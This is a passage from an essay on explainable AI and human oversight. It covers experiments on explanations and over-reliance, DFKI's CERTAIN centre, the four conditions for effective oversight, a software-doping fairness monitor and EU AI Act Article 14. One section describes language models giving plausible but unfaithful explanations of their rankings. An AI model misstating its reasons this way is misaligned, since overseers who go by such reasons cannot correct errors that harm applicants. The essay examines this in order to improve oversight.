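The control account has difficulties too. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski finds a gap in the role the account gives to reasons. As the title suggests, reasons don't always settle what to do. Herbert might know all the system's reasons, weigh them properly and still have no best candidate.

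### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The case for putting Herbert in the loop is much stronger if he can use an explanation to spot a bad recommendation. People don't automatically check a system's advice. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate.

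Recent experiments offer only modest support for explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four kinds of AI advice: a single combined recommendation or one broken into parts, each with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. There was no sign that they helped people reject wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

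In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants checked factual claims with an AI's help. Some received explanations that picked out relevant evidence and showed how it affected the system's verdict or its certainty. These explanations didn't make people rely more or less on wrong advice. The lack of an increase is encouraging, since earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports no significant difference in over-reliance between the groups (p = .307). Participants needed the explanations most when the system was wrong, but they said they used them less often then (48.1 per cent) than when it was right (55.5 per cent).

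Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, which used a reasoning task called RAVEN, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. With questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw explanations from a language model, probably because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. Herbert's situation is less favourable, since April's file can't show how long she would stay.

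Buijsman reads the older, mostly disappointing experiments more hopefully. People who saw common kinds of explanation often couldn't predict the system's behaviour any better, so they probably hadn't understood it, and the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce over-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites work in which explanations helped people judge when to delegate to an AI, provided the explanations made clear how human and machine reasoning differ. Baum and colleagues want something close to this for Herbert.

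These results don't refute the claim about responsibility, because the epistemic condition requires only that Herbert be in a position to know. If he has a clear explanation and ignores it, he may deserve blame. But if most people in his place would miss the error even with the explanation, it is harsh to say he was in a position to know, and the explanation may do more to shift blame onto him than to protect April. The results also weaken the argument from incentives, since fear of blame can't make Herbert catch errors he can't see.

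Buijsman proposes that organisations give AI a supporting role instead of having people check its decisions. People could then explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For instance, Herbert might use software to find missing documents and then compare the candidates himself. He would be responsible for his choice without knowing the system's reasons.

### Are a language model's stated reasons the real ones?

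A large language model can easily write Herbert a list of weighted reasons that would look like the explanation Baum and colleagues ask for. But the list is generated text, and it may sound convincing without describing what produced the ranking. In that case it is a confabulation, and Herbert will be weighing his own reasons against considerations that played no part in the ranking.

tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026), a blog post, describes research on a related problem. When models had to give the smallest change to an input that would have altered their output, they tended to propose changes too small to alter it. This is a second-hand report about counterfactuals, so it can't show how often models misstate their reasons. It does show why a plausible explanation needs testing.

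If a model's explanation for ranking April lower is that she might soon leave, a tester can remove the signs of that from her file and run the model again. If her rank stays the same, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive. If her rank changes when the tester alters only her name, an explanation that didn't mention her name left out something important. Herbert can't run these tests for every applicant, so the developer or an independent auditor would have to do it before he uses the system. If nobody does, and he rejects April because of a false explanation, the blame may belong to whoever gave him untested explanations to rely on.

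## What is CERTAIN, and how far does it continue the project?

The Centre for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN) wants to develop tests and certificates for AI systems, so that others can check a hiring system for a manager like Herbert, who can't test it himself before he relies on it. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a non-profit public-private partnership, launched the centre in Saarbrücken on 19 September 2023. According to DFKI's launch press release, *CERTAIN* (2023), the main goal is technology that guarantees that AI systems "perform exactly as they were designed to do".

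CERTAIN describes itself as a DFKI initiative and an open consortium that brings together science, business, politics and civil society. The EU's regional development fund and Saarland's economics ministry fund it through a project called toCERTAIN. DFKI's *ToCertain* presents this project as the foundation for building the centre. The regional funding comes with economic hopes. At the launch, DFKI promised to do more for start-ups, and Jürgen Barke, Saarland's innovation minister, said the state could become the focal point of trusted AI research in Europe.

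CERTAIN's four stated goals are to do research on trustworthy AI, set certification requirements with industry and standards bodies, connect Europe's scattered research, and communicate with the public. The technical work is meant to provide four kinds of guarantee, which DFKI illustrated at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, in 2025. DFKI's preview of the exhibit, *CERTAIN*, pairs each kind with a demonstration.

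| Guarantee | Approach | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| By design | Developers build in safety and fairness features that others can verify | Content checkers screen training data for security and fairness |
| By tools | Testers check reliability and robustness systematically | Tests check whether a generative system's outputs are admissible |
| By insight | Simulations and visualisations make critical decisions transparent | Visualisations and explanations show how a system decides |
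| By interaction | Developers use people's feedback to improve the system | An interface lets people change parameters and get new predictions |

Some of these are only loosely guarantees. Screening the training data doesn't ensure that a system learns the right things from it, and tests cover only the cases someone tries. A visualisation gives no assurance to a person who can't interpret it, a problem that the Explainable Intelligent Systems project (EIS) studied for years. At CERTAIN, explanation is one method among several.

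Much of the work CERTAIN describes is still planned. It intends to develop certification procedures and a training programme on the EU's AI Act, and it supports the idea of a European AI centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. In its accounts of its work, it doesn't name any system it has certified. Its mission statement includes defining "AI trust labels", but elsewhere it writes that it "does not create labels, but real orientation".

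So far, CERTAIN has mostly done research and held events. It lists seven projects, on subjects from disinformation to machine learning that continues over a system's lifetime. A Slovak institute leads at least one of them, so it is hard to tell how much of this work exists because of the centre. DFKI lists one publication under toCERTAIN, a four-page paper from July 2026 on a shared vocabulary for research on people and AI working together, but the list is incomplete, because toCERTAIN also helped fund a 2024 paper on human oversight. The centre has held two "Trusted AI Days". CERTAIN's *Recap of "2nd Trusted AI Day"* reports talks by a start-up founder, a federal security official and a French privacy researcher, and mentions new collaborations without naming any.

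### A successor to EIS?

The main link between EIS and CERTAIN is Kevin Baum. According to DFKI's *Kevin Baum is the new head of the CERTAIN Centre*, he became head on 1 December 2023, and he later sat on the centre's executive board. None of EIS's principal investigators appears on CERTAIN's boards or in its team. Philipp Slusallek, who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site, helped set up the centre and is its scientific director. CERTAIN opened eight months before the EIS grant ended, with a different funder and aim.

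Neither DFKI nor CERTAIN mentions EIS, or calls the centre its successor, in its accounts of the launch, Baum's appointment, the toCERTAIN project or the centre's mission and research. It seems more accurate to say that DFKI started a separate centre and chose Baum, an EIS researcher who was already deputy head of one of its departments, to lead it, and that he brought some of the project's interests with him.

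Baum's research group at DFKI is closer to EIS than the centre as a whole is. According to DFKI's *Research Group Responsible AI and Machine Ethics (RAIME)*, its members study how people and AI systems can make well-justified decisions when there is no agreed standard of what is right. They want decisions to rest on explicit reasons that people can question, with people remaining the final decision-makers, and they hope this will help close responsibility gaps. These are the concerns of the 2022 paper on responsibility, extended to how machines themselves should behave.

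The difference in outlook is clearest in Slusallek's remark about AI software at the launch: "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss its ethics." He has a point, because it is hard to judge a hiring program if nobody can say what it will do with the next application. Guarantees might also achieve some of what EIS hoped explanations would, since a reliable certificate, like a good clinical trial, could give a doctor good reason to believe that a system works properly.

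But a guarantee only assures people that a system meets its specification, and someone has to decide what goes into the specification. A developer could guarantee that a loan program always deducts points for certain postcodes. Ethics is needed to see what is wrong with that before anyone issues the guarantee. This is why Kästner and colleagues counted fairness as part of a system working properly, even where nobody had specified it. In its later descriptions of itself, CERTAIN comes closer to this view. It treats transparency as a precondition of accountability and calls for "genuine explainability" and for users to be able to step in and correct a system.

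### What a supervisor needs

EIS and CERTAIN overlap most clearly in their work on human oversight, in which a person supervises an AI system and can intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines when such supervision is effective. EIS, toCERTAIN and CPEC, the larger Saarbrücken research centre on understandable software, helped fund the paper. Its seven authors include Baum, Sterz, Hermanns and Langer from EIS, and legal scholars in Dresden.

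Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Unica, an imaginary supervisor in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023), shows what this involves. She works for a university where a program scores applicants for a doctoral programme in computer science, using their grades, a test result and the rank of their last university. Unica has to reject everyone below a certain score unless she finds something wrong with the scoring.

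Causal power means that she can make a difference. It may be enough that she can overrule a score and report the problem to the program's supplier. If the university routinely ignores what she does, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", like a stop button that doesn't work.

Epistemic access means she knows enough about her situation, including what the program does, where it might go wrong and what will happen if she steps in. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she may need to know things unrelated to software, such as which universities mainly educate people from a minority.

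Self-control means she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Drink, exhaustion and boredom can take this away. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Experts formulate “AI ground rules” for human supervision*, Sterz gives the example of a person who reviews 200 applications in a day and makes a mistake on the 201st.

For Unica, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks. A racist in her job could use the same power, knowledge and concentration to mark down applicants of colour. In a less extreme case, a supervisor may have two jobs that conflict. If Unica also had to recruit the strongest possible students, she might hesitate to correct an unfair score if that meant admitting someone who looks weaker on paper.

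According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has power, knowledge ("epistemic access") and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. The epistemic condition comes from the 2022 paper, but explanations matter less here than they did there. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, such as training, time pressure and job design. Making the system understandable is one of them, and in their table it supports only epistemic access, whereas training supports all four conditions. Some factors can both help and hinder. A supervisor who has to justify her decisions may pay more attention, but if she must file a report whenever she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it.

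Critics doubt that people can oversee AI systems at all. Organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then ask those same experts to supervise it. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but reply that nobody can settle the question without first defining effective oversight. Under their definition, Unica has enough epistemic access if she knows enough to achieve her aims, and how effective she has to be depends on the context. The university can therefore use the definition to work out what to look for, but not to determine whether Unica in particular is good enough.

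Other researchers have since used the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and theories of work design to advise interface designers. Its advice largely agrees with the conditions and makes them more concrete. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight involving a drone crash, supports the link to responsibility. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash. The experiment is about how responsible people feel, though, which may differ from how responsible they are.

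### From diesel cars to doctoral applicants

Unica's biggest problem is epistemic access, because a score doesn't show whether it is fair. Biewer and colleagues propose a tool for this, adapted from a method for detecting cheating by carmakers. EIS and CPEC funded the work, and the preprint appeared shortly before CERTAIN opened, so this line of research predates the centre.

"Software doping" means hidden functions that work against the user's interests. In the diesel scandal, manufacturers fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned off the exhaust cleaning in other conditions. This was easy because the test was a single 1,180-second speed profile. Biewer and colleagues check what happens when someone drives a little differently. They call a car "clean" if its emissions stay close to its official test result whenever its speed stays close to the official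 profile. To find a drive that breaks this rule, an algorithm repeatedly alters the speed profile, mostly keeping the changes that bring it closer to a violation.

The search takes hundreds of attempts or more, which is too many for a real car. The team therefore recorded six drives with two Audi A6 cars, one registered in 2020 and its successor from 2021, and predicted the nitrogen oxide emissions of any other drive from what the car had emitted at similar speeds and accelerations. The speed could differ from the official profile by up to 15 km/h. For the older car, they predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre on the official profile and allowed 88 more, which set the limit at 174. The algorithm found a drive with predicted emissions of 182. For the newer car, they predicted 9 and allowed 40 more, and the worst drive found in 100 searches had predicted emissions of only 11. Nobody had yet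 driven the suspicious profile in the real car, so the result is a lead to follow up and doesn't prove doping.

The fairness monitor applies the same idea to people. It compares a real applicant with invented ones and requires that

difference in score ≤ f(difference between the applications),

where f is a function that sets how large a gap in scores is acceptable. An earlier definition of fairness, by Dwork and others, multiplies the difference between two applicants by a constant. Biewer and colleagues show with a made-up hiring program why this can be too crude. John has a skill mark of 0.20 and an overall score of 0.53, and an otherwise identical applicant with a skill mark of 0.19 scores 0.50. They regard this small jump as normal, and a constant of 6.7 just permits it. But the same constant also permits a second program to give John 0.67 and someone with a skill mark of 0.13 only 0.49,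 which they regard as unfair. Their example of f is stricter about larger differences. It allows a gap of about 0.037 in the first comparison, where the actual gap is 0.03, and about 0.126 in the second, where the actual gap is 0.18.

For each applicant, the monitor searches for the invented counterpart that comes closest to breaking the rule, or breaks it most badly, and shows it to Unica. In the story, it flags three of 4,096 applicants. Alexa's score is low enough for rejection, but a counterpart who differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers scores far higher. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour. Another John has an average score, but his counterpart scores much lower. Unica sees John's poor grades and 13 per cent test result and rejects him. Eugene's top score also looks too high, but he would have gone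 through to the next round anyway.

The monitor gives Unica a counterfactual, which she has to interpret herself, rather than the program's reasons, which Baum and colleagues wanted Herbert to have. The counterfactual is more dependable than a generated explanation because the counterpart's score comes from running the actual program, so it can't be a confabulation. The monitor also tests every applicant, which no manager could do by hand.

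The monitor has serious limits, which Biewer and colleagues acknowledge. It finds only unfair treatment of individuals by the program itself, so it misses unfairness to groups and unfairness from other sources, such as biased grades. If it finds nothing, the score may still be unfair, and Unica might trust the program more than she should. The hardest problem is choosing f and the measure of how much two applicants differ, because whoever decides how much a university's rank should count has already decided much of what is fair. Biewer and colleagues call their admissions case a toy example, and they had planned but not yet run studies comparing people's decisions with and without the monitor.

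### What the law requires, and how to check it

Oversight has become urgent because of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must come to its deployer in a form that enables supervisors to:

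- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list, but hardly anything about intentions. They also think the list is uneven, because it ranges from something as concrete as a stop button to something as vague as a proper understanding of a system's limitations. The article mentions only the system's output, but Unica can't judge a score without understanding what went into it.

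Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

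It is also unclear how to check compliance. In the short position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches but report no experiment of their own. According to CERTAIN's *Executive Board Member Kevin Baum co-publishes research paper on Human Oversight*, the paper was the first result of a group of about 50 experts whom GovTech Campus Deutschland had brought together.

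One approach is a checklist, with which an auditor might ask whether someone has told Unica about automation bias, whether she has had training and whether she can stop the program. This is cheap, but she could meet every requirement and still approve bad scores. The other approach is to test whether oversight works. Supervisors monitor a system for a set time, and the auditor records whether they notice faulty outputs and override the right ones. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that such studies take money and expertise, that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two by adding an empirical test where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

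A clear result on a checklist shouldn't be enough for a job like Unica's. In one of the experiments described earlier, people overrode wrong advice only about 40 per cent of the time, and you couldn't learn that from a list of training courses and buttons. A university could slip a few applications with deliberately distorted scores into her pile and count how many she catches. This works for obvious errors but is much harder for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so the testers would first have to agree on which scores are wrong.

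*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a template for planning and documenting oversight, which grew out of a research seminar and builds on the four conditions. The template is meant to help developers, deployers and regulators assess whether an arrangement is coherent, effective and feasible, and the paper reports improving it through several case studies. Organisations can use it while they wait for the standards, but a university could fill it in conscientiously without knowing how many unfair scores Unica misses.
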